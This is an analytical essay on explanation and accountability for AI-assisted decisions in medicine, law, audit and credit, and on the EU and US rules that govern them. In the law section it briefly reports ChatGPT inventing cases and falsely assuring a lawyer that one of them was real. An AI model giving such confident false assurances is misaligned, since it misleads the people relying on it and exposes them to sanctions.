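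Explanations may make the affected person seem responsible by making her appear to be in control. Suppose the bank's letter says that the bakery would have got its loan if it had been trading for two more years. The refusal now sounds like the result of the owner's timing, although she had no say in the rule and cannot make her business older. Even when a counterfactual names something that can be changed, she may not have the means to change it.

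Developers could exploit both effects because they choose which explanations people see. They might present the system as the decision-maker, or stress how much power applicants have to improve their scores. The paper compares this to "dark patterns", website designs that trick users into choices that benefit the company. It recommends using readable models instead of post hoc explanations, recording the human choices made at every stage, and adopting binding regulation to stop companies from using explanations as a substitute for responsibility.

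Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, three of the four researchers who made this prediction about how people would react, later tested part of it in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), in experiments with 1,153 participants. They described harmful decisions by AI systems and asked participants how much they blamed the system, its developers and its users. Whether the system gave a simple explanation made no difference to how much any of them were blamed. This is evidence against the prediction that explanations would attract blame to the machine, and it doesn't support the opposite hope that they would lead people to blame the humans responsible.

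When the system gave an openly discriminatory reason, such as race or gender, participants blamed its developers and users more, but not the system itself. In the later studies, blame for developers depended largely on how unfair the decision seemed, while blame for users depended more on how harmful it seemed. Blame for the system depended mostly on whether participants thought it made sense to blame a machine at all. Those who did blamed it about as much as they blamed the people.

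These results are better for April than the original prediction. An explanation that reveals discrimination makes people angrier with the humans involved, which is roughly what Baum and colleagues want. But different methods can produce different explanations of the same output, and a developer that wants to avoid this anger has a motive to choose one that mentions her postcode instead of her race. The experiments did not measure how much people blamed the applicants, so the worry about the bakery owner remains untested.

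### People still want reasons

People do care about explanations. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021) based two surveys on the cases of 100 real defendants from Florida whom COMPAS had scored. In the first, 200 people read about bail decisions in which a judge had followed the advice of either an AI program or another judge. In the second, 194 people read about decisions that the program or a judge had made alone. For each of eight cases, participants rated how much they agreed with statements such as "the AI program should justify its advice".

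Survey participants agreed more strongly with the duty to justify the decision than with any other kind of responsibility, for both humans and AI. They expected slightly more justification from human advisers than from AI advisers, by 0.17 points on a seven-point scale, but there was no significant difference when the judge or the program took the decision alone. Participants agreed much less that either should be blamed or should pay compensation, again with similar ratings for humans and AI. They gave humans more responsibility than AI for protecting defendants' rights and preventing new crimes.

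The participants were younger, better educated and more liberal than the US population. They also never saw an AI justify itself, so the study shows what they demanded but not whether an explanation would have satisfied them. Together with the later experiments, it still suggests that people want explanations for the sake of answerability, and that receiving one does little by itself to change whom they blame. This fits better with Coeckelbergh's argument that the affected person is owed reasons than with the argument that explanations are needed to find a culprit.

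### What changes a jury's mind

Blame has practical consequences when a jury decides whether a professional was negligent. Real malpractice trials take years and most cases settle in private, so researchers ask ordinary people to act as jurors in invented ones. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment with more than 1,300 participants. In one of its two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it and the radiologist had disagreed.

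Information about the AI's mistakes could help the radiologist. Some participants learned how often the AI was wrong when it reported that a scan was normal. In the version where both the AI and the radiologist missed the bleeding, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from a half to a third. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that many people think of AI as "magic" and have more sympathy for a doctor who contradicts it once they learn that it makes errors.

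Blame also depended on when the radiologist saw the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people considered a case in which the AI had correctly flagged a scan but the radiologist had found no bleeding. Her conclusion and the harm to the patient were the same in both versions of the case. When she had looked at the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% sided with the patient. When she had first read it without the AI and then looked again with its result, 52.9% did.

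Jurors may have good grounds for some of these differences. A radiologist who ignores a correct warning had more reason to look again than one who received no warning, and reading a scan twice is evidence of care. How much blame she deserves depends on what she knew at the time. If nine in ten of the AI's warnings are false alarms, dismissing one may be reasonable even when it turns out to be right. Dismissing a warning is worse if it marks the exact place of the bleeding. These experiments varied whether the AI raised the alarm but did not vary whether it explained why.

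A third experiment separates the effect of the AI's advice from the quality of the treatment. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors in 2023 and 2024. In Germany, court-appointed experts largely decide whether a doctor was careless, so the German doctors stood in for them. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after receiving a standard or non-standard dose of chemotherapy. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same choice.

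| Dose the doctor chose | Dose the AI recommended | US adults | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Non-standard | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Non-standard | Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Non-standard | Standard | 4.74 | 4.73 |

US participants rated the same dose about 0.4 points higher when the AI had recommended it. Among German adults, the AI's agreement made a significant difference to ratings only for the standard dose, and among German doctors only for the non-standard one. When the AI recommended a non-standard dose, participants judged doctors who accepted the advice and doctors who rejected it about equally reasonable. This result does not support some legal scholars' fear that doctors would avoid AI because juries would punish them for following its advice to depart from standard care.

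This pattern is unhelpful for catching errors, though. A doctor who overrules a false alarm prevents needless treatment and isn't sued for it, but if she overrules a correct warning, she may be sued, and the AI's result will count against her. Grayson Baird, a co-author of the scan-reading study, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that this risk pressures radiologists to go along with the AI. Patients then face extra scans and anxiety.

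Baum and colleagues expected the threat of blame to make managers more careful. The mock trials suggest that it may also make professionals more likely to follow the AI's advice, and a human in the loop who always agrees with the AI can't catch its errors. Professionals defer less when they form a judgement before seeing the AI's advice. Herbert did this when he read the ten leading applications himself, which would make him easier to defend.

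### Blame lands on whoever is left

People sometimes blame an AI system even though no court can hold it liable. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 US participants to divide the fault for harms involving generative AI among the victim, the company that deployed the system, the user and the AI itself. In one case, a fraudster cloned a woman's voice from her online videos and convinced her husband that she had been kidnapped. Thirty-six percent of participants assigned some fault to the AI.

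The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again. Participants often moved some of the AI's share to the user or the victim, rather than all of it to the company that had deployed the AI. This happened in between 27% and 73% of the cases where participants had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers calculated it. Assigning fault to victims can leave them without compensation, because some US rules deny it to a victim who bears any fault at all.

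The number of people in an account of harm also affects how much each is blamed. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports that when the account included a developer, participants judged the AI about the same as without one but held the human user less responsible. They judged the developer just as harshly for skipping safety tests as for running them and ignoring the results. The experiment did not test whether adding a user reduces the blame on the developer. If it does, a company that puts Herbert's name on every rejection may draw attention away from the developer and from the executives who bought the system. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human operator in such a position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

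None of this changes who deserves the blame. A woman who posted videos of herself did not become more at fault when the AI was no longer on the list, and Herbert is not more at fault because his is the only name April knows. These experiments therefore don't undermine Baum and colleagues' appeal to justice, which concerns whom April could fairly resent. Their appeal to incentives is weaker because it depends on whom people actually blame. If people blame the wrong person, the developer has less reason to fix the system.

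## What must professionals be able to explain when they use AI?

Doctors, lawyers and auditors had to give reasons for their work long before AI. A patient can ask why her doctor wants to operate, a judge can ask a lawyer where a quotation comes from, and an inspector can review an auditor's files. In Bovens's terms, each profession has forums, some of which can end a career. Regulators have mostly extended these duties to cover AI. How much of an AI system a professional has to understand depends on what she can check without understanding it, which differs a great deal between the three professions.

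### Can the clinician check the recommendation?

In the United States, a clinician's ability to check a recommendation helps determine whether the software behind it counts as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration regulates devices, but Congress has exempted some software that advises clinicians. The agency explains how it reads the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software must meet four conditions to qualify:

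1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as the trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information of the kind clinicians discuss, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
3. It gives a health professional recommendations without replacing her judgement.
4. Its purpose includes letting her "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

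The fourth condition is close to what Baum and colleagues want for Herbert. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by telling clinicians which patients the software is for, what information it uses, and how they built and tested it. The clinician should also see the relevant facts about her patient, including any missing or unexpected values. These recommendations apply even if the algorithm is complicated or a trade secret.

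One FDA example is software that lists treatments for kidney failure. It cites the practice guidelines it follows, shows how the patient's details match their criteria, and flags gaps in the record. A doctor can check all of this against documents she already knows how to read.

The output of a model trained on thousands of patient records may not be based on any guideline. The FDA does not exclude such models, but most of the information it recommends for them describes the model in general. A doctor might learn that the developers tested the model on patients like hers without learning why it ranked one drug first. The FDA adds that understanding how the software applied its logic to the patient will help her. That comes closer to a reason explanation, but the guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the condition in another way.

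Software that fails one of the conditions is still legal, but it counts as a device, and its developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective. US law therefore treats clinician review and FDA oversight as alternatives. This is a reasonable compromise between London, who would judge opaque systems by their results, and those who insist on explanations. It also means that software for reading scans remains a device no matter how good its explanations are.

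The FDA also considers how much time people have to review a prediction. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may avoid regulation as a device, but software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours does not, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review it. The FDA is also concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, which gets worse when people have to act quickly. According to the National Law Review, the agency has dropped most of its earlier language under which urgency alone was enough to fail the third condition. Urgency now matters mainly because it prevents review, and the same reasoning applies to a loan officer who has only three minutes per file.

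The weak point of the fourth condition is that it concerns the software's purpose. Even if a developer provides everything the FDA recommends, clinicians may still accept bad advice, as Jabbour's experiment with biased models suggests. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether their design works for users. Planting errors in the advice during such a test would show whether clinicians really review it.

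### A label for predictive tools

Another federal rule covers government-certified software for patients' records. More than 96% of US hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use it, according to the National Law Review. Since January 2025, developers have had to provide 31 facts, called source attributes, about any predictive tool they supply with certified software, such as an alert for sepsis. The attributes listed in HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) include who developed and funded the tool, what it is for, which uses are out of scope, and what data the developers trained and tested it on. Users must be able to open a plain-language version within the software. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compares these "model cards" to nutrition labels.

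A doctor can learn from a model card that nobody tested the tool on children, and a hospital can use the card to help decide whether to turn the tool on. But the doctor cannot learn from it why the tool raised an alert for a particular patient.

The requirement will soon end. In October 2026 the health department's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) finalised the HTI-5 rule, which removes the model cards and developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC kept its proposal to remove the model cards but scaled back its plan to abolish 34 of its 60 certification criteria. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it abolished 14.

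Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for removing the cards: clinicians rarely opened them while treating patients, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some commenters replied that the cards' main readers were the hospital committees that buy and supervise software.

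The commenters have the better argument. A nurse who sees an alert forty times a week has no reason to read its label each time, but somebody at the hospital should have read it before the first alert. Hospitals can still ask for the same 31 facts in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic advises, though a small rural hospital may not have the bargaining power to get them. The FDA also recommends that developers give clinicians much of this information if they want their products to stay outside the device rules, but each developer first judges for itself whether its product falls outside them.

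Nonalgorithmic describes another case in which a label would not have been enough. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, is testing AI in six states to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. The figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the cases, which means they reversed more than half of the AI's non-approvals. Part of the vendors' pay comes from the savings on denied treatments. A label that mentioned this funding might have made a reader suspicious, but records of the clinicians' decisions were needed to show how often they disagreed with the AI.

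### Sharing responsibility in a hospital

Even a well-informed hospital will sometimes get a bad result from following a good AI system. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, by Benjamin Lang, Sven Nyholm and Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby, centres on a radiologist who suspects that a tumour is malignant. An AI system with a better record than he has reports with high confidence that the tumour is benign. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies.

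They do not think he deserves all the blame, because he had good grounds to trust the system and no way to find out why it disagreed with him. They propose that the people involved voluntarily take responsibility for what remains, and that they divide it up:

- The hospital and its clinicians explain recommendations to patients and make amends for harm.
- The developers try to anticipate where errors will occur and to stop past errors from happening again.

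They justify this by arguing that everyone involved chose the system knowing that it would make some mistakes nobody could predict or explain. The choice may well have been right, since without the system they would have missed tumours that it can detect and radiologists cannot. But those who made the choice should bear its consequences. Lang and his co-authors borrow the philosopher Shlomo Cohen's idea of "forced supererogation", a situation in which a person must either do more than duty normally requires or do wrong without being blameworthy.

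The radiologist would tell the family that he relied on a technology that rarely makes mistakes, that he gave the patient false reassurance, and that he is sorry. The hospital might help with the family's losses even if it does not consider the error malpractice, and the developer would use the case to improve the model.

This advice is humane, but the radiologist's statement explains only why he trusted the system, not why the system was wrong. Lang and colleagues hold that people can have a duty only if they are able to fulfil it, and that an opaque system may leave clinicians unable to explain a diagnosis. Volunteering to explain it doesn't make them able to. The hospital can answer for its reliance on the system, which may be most of what a bereaved family wants, as it was for the parents in Kiener's lorry case, but a patient deciding whether to have the biopsy also needs an explanation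 of the diagnosis.

The proposal also depends on goodwill. A family could treat the apology as an admission and sue. Lang and colleagues reply that a system that reduces errors should also reduce lawsuits overall, but that does little to help a radiologist who is sued after apologising. Developers have less reason to volunteer, since patients rarely meet them. The work Lang and colleagues assign to developers also overlaps with the risk management that HTI-5 will no longer require of them.

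### An AI that prescribes

Utah is testing AI prescribing with gradually decreasing physician oversight. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a state-approved pilot in which its AI can issue new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026). A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

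The physician's responsibility changes at each stage, but none of the stages requires anyone to explain the AI's choices. For the first 100 patients, she is a human in the loop who can compare each prescription with the patient's details and decide whether she would have written it herself, so she can fairly answer for it. From the 101st patient, she can correct a mistake but not prevent it, like a senior doctor who reviews a trainee's notes at the end of the day. Once she checks only a sample, she answers for the decision to let the system continue rather than for individual prescriptions, most of which she will never see.

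The more cases a physician reviews in the early stages, the rarer the mistakes she is likely to find. If the AI made an unsuitable choice for one patient in 100, there would be a 37% chance of no such mistake among the first 100 patients, but less than a 1% chance of none among 500. A physician who reviewed 500 cases and found nothing wrong could therefore be fairly confident that the error rate was under about 0.6%, provided that she can recognise the mistakes. This estimate does not cover rare groups of patients who did not appear among the 500.

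Having a physician review only a weekly sample of prescriptions may be good enough for acne creams. There are few treatments to choose from, a poor choice usually does limited harm, and the patient can see whether her skin improves. None of this is true of chemotherapy, and a good record with creams would not justify extending the arrangement to it. A patient who reacts badly also needs someone to ask. The physician may never have seen her prescription, so the company has to name someone else who will answer.

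### Lawyers have to check the output

A radiologist often has to act on an AI system's prediction without being able to know whether it is true. But a lawyer can look up a case citation that an AI system provides, so the professional rules for lawyers focus on verification.

The American Bar Association (ABA), whose model rules are the basis for most states' rules, addressed generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 in July 2024. Under the opinion, lawyers do not have to become experts in the technology, but they need a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do. How much they must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who has compared a tool's summaries with a sample of the contracts and found them accurate may not have to read the rest. But she must review the AI's output, including the citations, and correct any errors before she files anything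 in court.

Under the opinion, a lawyer must also tell a client whether she used AI if the client asks. She must tell the client without being asked if the output will influence a significant decision, such as when she uses AI to estimate how a case will turn out. The opinion is only advice, but courts and state bars can punish lawyers under their own rules.

Courts have often penalized lawyers for submitting fake citations generated by AI since 2023, when a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited six cases invented by ChatGPT. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had replied that it was. A longer explanation from the chatbot would not have helped him, but he could have settled the question in a minute by searching a legal database.

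Later penalties have been heavier. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama, Anna Manasco, concluded that fines were not deterring lawyers. She removed three lawyers from a case, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. One had inserted citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and the other two had let their names go on the filings without checking the citations either. She did not sanction their firm. Two months later a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which 21 of the 23 case quotations were invented. It refused to award legal fees to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't noticed the fake quotations.

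There is no responsibility gap in these cases. The AI's error does not excuse the lawyers, because they could easily have discovered that the citations were invented without knowing how a language model invents them.

Checking is harder when a lawyer uses AI to choose a jury. US lawyers can reject some potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of race or sex. Software that ranks jurors might use such characteristics without the lawyer's knowledge, which puts her in Herbert's position. She cannot look up in a database whether the ranking is fair. The ABA's Formal Opinion 517 (2025) advises lawyers to find out in general terms how such software works before relying on it. Even in a profession that relies on verification, a lawyer has to know something about the model when she cannot verify its output.

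### Auditors write for a stranger

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they are reliable. The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires auditors to keep a file from which an experienced auditor with no previous connection to the job can understand what the team did, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded. The file must also identify who did the work, who reviewed it and when. UK auditors must meet a very similar standard.

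Suppose an AI tool scans two million bookkeeping entries and selects 60 for auditors to investigate. The auditors can compare those 60 with the invoices, so the tool's reasons for selecting them hardly matter. It is harder to justify leaving the other 1,999,940 unchecked. If one of them hides a fraud, an inspector will want to know why the auditors thought it was safe to skip them, and "the tool gave them low scores" doesn't give the inspector enough information to assess that decision.

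The team could give a better answer even if it couldn't explain any single score. It could record which version of the tool it used, with what settings and data, and what it did about each of the 60. It could also record how the firm had tested the tool, for instance by planting suspicious entries and counting how many it found. In 2024 the PCAOB amended its standards to cover technology-assisted analysis, including how auditors investigate the items the analysis flags. The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

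In June 2025, the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits, with a worked example and advice on documentation. Its review, released at the same time, found that the six largest audit firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected audit quality. A firm can therefore document every use of a tool without knowing whether the tool improves its audits.

### When a duty to explain becomes a trap

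Elish takes the term "moral crumple zone" from the part of a car that protects the people inside in a crash. She uses it for cases where the person nearest to a system is blamed for its failure despite having had little control over it, which protects the technology instead of the person.

One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot had switched off, so the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. They made serious mistakes, but years of automation had also left them badly prepared for its failure.

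The person in the crumple zone may be partly at fault. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the police, the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had assigned her alone to monitor a system that seldom required intervention. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

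Professionals can easily be blamed for AI errors they had little chance of catching, because they sign off on the results. If a hospital buys an opaque system, allows two minutes per scan and requires a radiologist to confirm that he has reviewed each result, he is signing for a review he had no real chance to carry out. An on-screen explanation can make his position worse, because a lawyer can later argue that the warning was visible. If most competent colleagues would also have missed the error, the hospital managers who set those conditions should answer for it, along with the developer if the explanation was misleading.

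The same duty protects the doctor if he has enough time and access to the evidence. He can show that he read the scan before looking at the AI's result, and why he disagreed with it. The duty also gives professionals a reason to refuse. An auditor who has to document her work can tell a partner that she won't use an untested tool, and a lawyer can insist on an hour to check citations because her licence depends on it. Herbert has no professional body to support him if he tells his employer that he cannot responsibly sign the rejections.

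The FDA's treatment of urgent decisions gives clinicians some protection from the trap, because a developer cannot avoid device oversight by relying on review by a clinician who has no time for it. HTI-5 does the opposite, because hospitals will lose guaranteed access to information about predictive tools but will still owe patients the same care.

| Profession | Duty when using AI | Who can demand an answer | Evidence that the professional has met it |
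|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Use her own judgement and, where the software is meant to support it, review the basis of the recommendation | Patients, hospitals, licensing boards and courts | Her own assessment, the patient's data, and a note of why she accepted or rejected the advice |
| Law | Understand the tool's limits and check its output, including every citation filed in court | Clients, judges and state bars | The cited cases themselves, and tests of the tool on a sample of documents |
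| Audit | Record the work so that an experienced outsider can follow it | Reviewers within the firm, inspectors and regulators | The tool's version, settings, data and test results, and the follow-up of each flagged item |

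## What explanations does the law demand, and who is liable without them?

Herbert and the loan officer don't answer to a professional board, so April and the bakery owner have to rely on the general law. Some laws entitle people to reasons for decisions about them, while others make a company pay for harm even if nobody can explain how it happened. Many people benefit from only one of these two kinds of law.

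### A phone contract for €10 a month

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer, called CK in court documents, a contract for €10 a month. The operator had relied on an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit scores. The refusal was hard to understand because CK's credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

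The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given CK this information or adequate reasons for withholding it. The ruling was final, but the city authority that should have enforced it decided that the company had already told her enough, so she took the matter to the Administrative Court of Vienna.

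That court had an ambitious idea of what she should receive. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm* lists the items:

- the data the company had processed to produce each factor in the score
- the mathematical formula
- the value it had given CK on each factor
- how finely it divided each factor into bands
- the scores it had calculated for other people by the same rule, from six months before hers to six months after

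The last item would have let her check whether the company treated her like everyone else, though it would have somewhat reduced other people's privacy. Before deciding, the Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR requires.

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that CK can understand which of her data it used, and how, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). Handing over an algorithm would not be enough, because she could not understand it. The court suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. CDBF reads the judgment as creating a genuine right to an explanation, meant to let people give their side and contest the decision.

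This is close to what Coeckelbergh wants for the affected person. The words "actually applied" describe a faithful explanation, so reasons taken from an imitation of the scoring system, which Rudin warns against, might not qualify. Counterfactuals come from the real system, but they can still be useless as advice when a refusal has several grounds.

Companies often refuse to explain their scores, claiming that the scoring method is a trade secret. Under the ruling, Dun & Bradstreet must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against CK's and decides how much she may see. A country also may not make it a rule to deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. According to Datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, a section of Austria's data protection act breaks EU law for this reason.

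The procedure helps with secrecy but not with complexity, since a judge would understand a neural network's weights no better than CK.

### When a score counts as a decision

The phone operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, had turned CK down. The scoring company still owed her an explanation, for reasons set out in an earlier case.

A German woman whose bank had turned down her loan application asked the credit bureau SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weights of the factors secret. It also argued that it made no decisions, because it only supplied information to lenders. In December 2023 the CJEU rejected this argument and held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

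Without the court's ruling, the woman would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. SCHUFA knew how it had produced the score but claimed it had made no decision, while the bank had made the decision but could not explain the score. This is the problem of many hands with only two parties, and the court solved it by placing the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which had the knowledge.

The GDPR rule covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. If the loan officer studies the bakery's accounts, visits the shop and treats the score as one consideration among several, the rule may not apply to anyone. If she has three minutes per file and nearly always follows the score, it probably applies to the software company or the bank, depending on which of them produces the score. The GDPR also protects only people, so the bakery owner can use it if she trades under her own name, but a limited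 company cannot.

### Who owes what under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, fills the first of these gaps. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, one reason for the law is that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, and so cannot tell whether it treated someone unfairly. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III of the act lists many of these by use, including software that sorts CVs or scores people's credit.

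*Article 86* of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, sets out the right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a listed high-risk system, so a company does not avoid it by having an employee sign the decision letter. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

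The phrase "main elements of the decision" is vaguer than Baum and colleagues would want. A bank might truthfully answer that the system produced a score, that the score was below the cut-off and that an officer confirmed the refusal. The bakery owner would still not know what counted against her. CDBF suggests that the judgment in CK's case could help determine how much Article 86 requires. If courts follow it, an answer like the bank's will not satisfy Article 86.

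Her claim is against the bank, which may not have the information. *Article 13*, as published by the European Commission, addresses this by requiring developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. They must also describe any features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable". Developers could read this as allowing them to sell a system without such features, but they would then find it harder to show that deployers can interpret its output.

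*Article 14*, in the same European Commission edition, requires developers to supply the system in a form that lets the people overseeing it understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and remain aware of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, examines how unevenly the act divides responsibility for that bias between developers and deployers. Awareness is a modest aim, since a warning about over-reliance would not have given the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment the knowledge or time to find the model's errors.

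| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | Start date for Annex III systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and an interpretable output (Article 13) | Developer | Deployer | 2 December 2027 |
| A system that people can oversee and overrule (Article 14) | Developer | Deployer and its staff | 2 December 2027 |
| Notice that a high-risk system is involved in a decision (Article 26) | Deployer | Affected person | 2 December 2027 |
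| Explanation of the decision (Article 86) | Deployer | Affected person | 2 August 2026, subject to the doubts below |

The developer owes the affected person nothing in any of these rows. April can question Herbert's employer, and the employer can question the software company, but April cannot question the software company directly. The act also requires high-risk systems to keep logs, because without them the employer might be unable to reconstruct her case.

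In 2026, lawmakers weakened a duty that directly affects Herbert. Companies originally had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who use AI know enough about it. They now have to "support the development" of that knowledge and need not guarantee any particular level, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank. Baum and colleagues might blame Herbert's employer for failing to prepare him, but the new wording makes that failure harder to establish in law.

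The same amendments made it easier to look for bias. EU privacy law restricts the use of data on race, health or sexual orientation, but under the new rules deployers as well as developers may process such data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Herbert's employer could use such data to check how the system ranks Black women, but the amendments do not require it to.

### Did the delay postpone the right to an explanation?

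The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the AI Omnibus, postponed the main rules for Annex III systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards and national authorities that did not yet exist. Vera Lúcia Raposo, who considers the AI Act too demanding, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that the EU has only gained time.

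The regulation postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III of the act, which contain the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, the requirements for those systems, and the duties of developers and deployers. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which is part of Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without a date of their own keep the general one, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as the date for that article. The bakery owner therefore already has the right to an explanation on paper.

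She may not be able to use it yet. Article 86 covers only a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the rule that makes listed systems high-risk, Article 6, is in the postponed Section 1. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027. She could reply that the list is already law and includes credit scoring. But Article 6 also exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, so being on the list does not by itself make a system high-risk.

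The other, more serious obstacle is the amended Article 111, which covers high-risk systems that reach the market before the postponed rules begin. The act applies to "operators" of these systems, a term that includes deployers, only if the design changes significantly after that date. Only the prohibitions in Article 5 apply regardless. Read literally, this rules out a claim under Article 86 against any private bank that uses a scoring system already on sale today, until the developer redesigns the system.

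The recitals extend the exemption to later units of the same type and model, as long as the developer sold at least one unit before the deadline and the design stays the same. Developers therefore have a reason to put their products on the market before December 2027. Banks often retrain credit models on new data, and it is unclear whether retraining counts as a change in design.

The exemption can arguably be read more narrowly. The recitals present it as a way to give developers time and spare existing products new certification, and explaining a decision to a customer requires neither. A court would therefore have to choose between the exemption's purpose, which favours the bakery owner, and its wording, which favours the bank. There is less room for dispute over systems meant for public authorities, because their developers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

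Even if she wins the argument, the bank would have to explain its decisions before it had any right under the act to the developer's instructions, which it would gain only in December 2027. Until then, it also would not have to tell her that a high-risk system was involved, so she might not know that she had anything to ask about. She might also have trouble finding a regulator to complain to. When FPF reviewed progress in 2026, only a limited number of EU countries had notified the Commission of their central contact points for enforcing the act.

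For now, she is better off relying on the GDPR, if she is eligible. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that it may have limited effect because it "lingers in the shadow" of the GDPR. That seems right for fully automated decisions. Where a person like Herbert has real influence on the result, Article 86 could add a lot, once it clearly applies.

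### American lenders have to give reasons

US lenders had to explain refusals long before they used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses a consumer credit must notify them within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give specific reasons or tell them how to get them. The reasons must be the principal ones, and citing an internal policy or a score below the cut-off is not enough.

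Businesses have this right too. If the bakery were in Ohio and took in no more than $1 million a year, the bank would have to give its owner reasons or tell her that she could ask for them. The owner of a larger business would have to request them in writing within 60 days. Here American law protects the bakery's owner better than EU law, because it applies even if she trades as a company and even if a person made the final decision.

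In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, then the most active federal agency on the question, stated in a circular that a lender may not use a model to refuse credit if it cannot identify the specific reasons for the refusal, however complex the model is. A second circular, in 2023, warned lenders against picking the nearest item from the government's sample list of reasons when the real reason was something else. For instance, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where she shopped could not just write "purchasing history". Circulars are only guidance, which an agency can change, but the statute and the regulation themselves require lenders to state specific reasons.

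This is the closest any of these laws comes to Robbins's position. A bank may use an opaque model to find promising customers, but to refuse people it needs a model or method that lets it identify the reasons.

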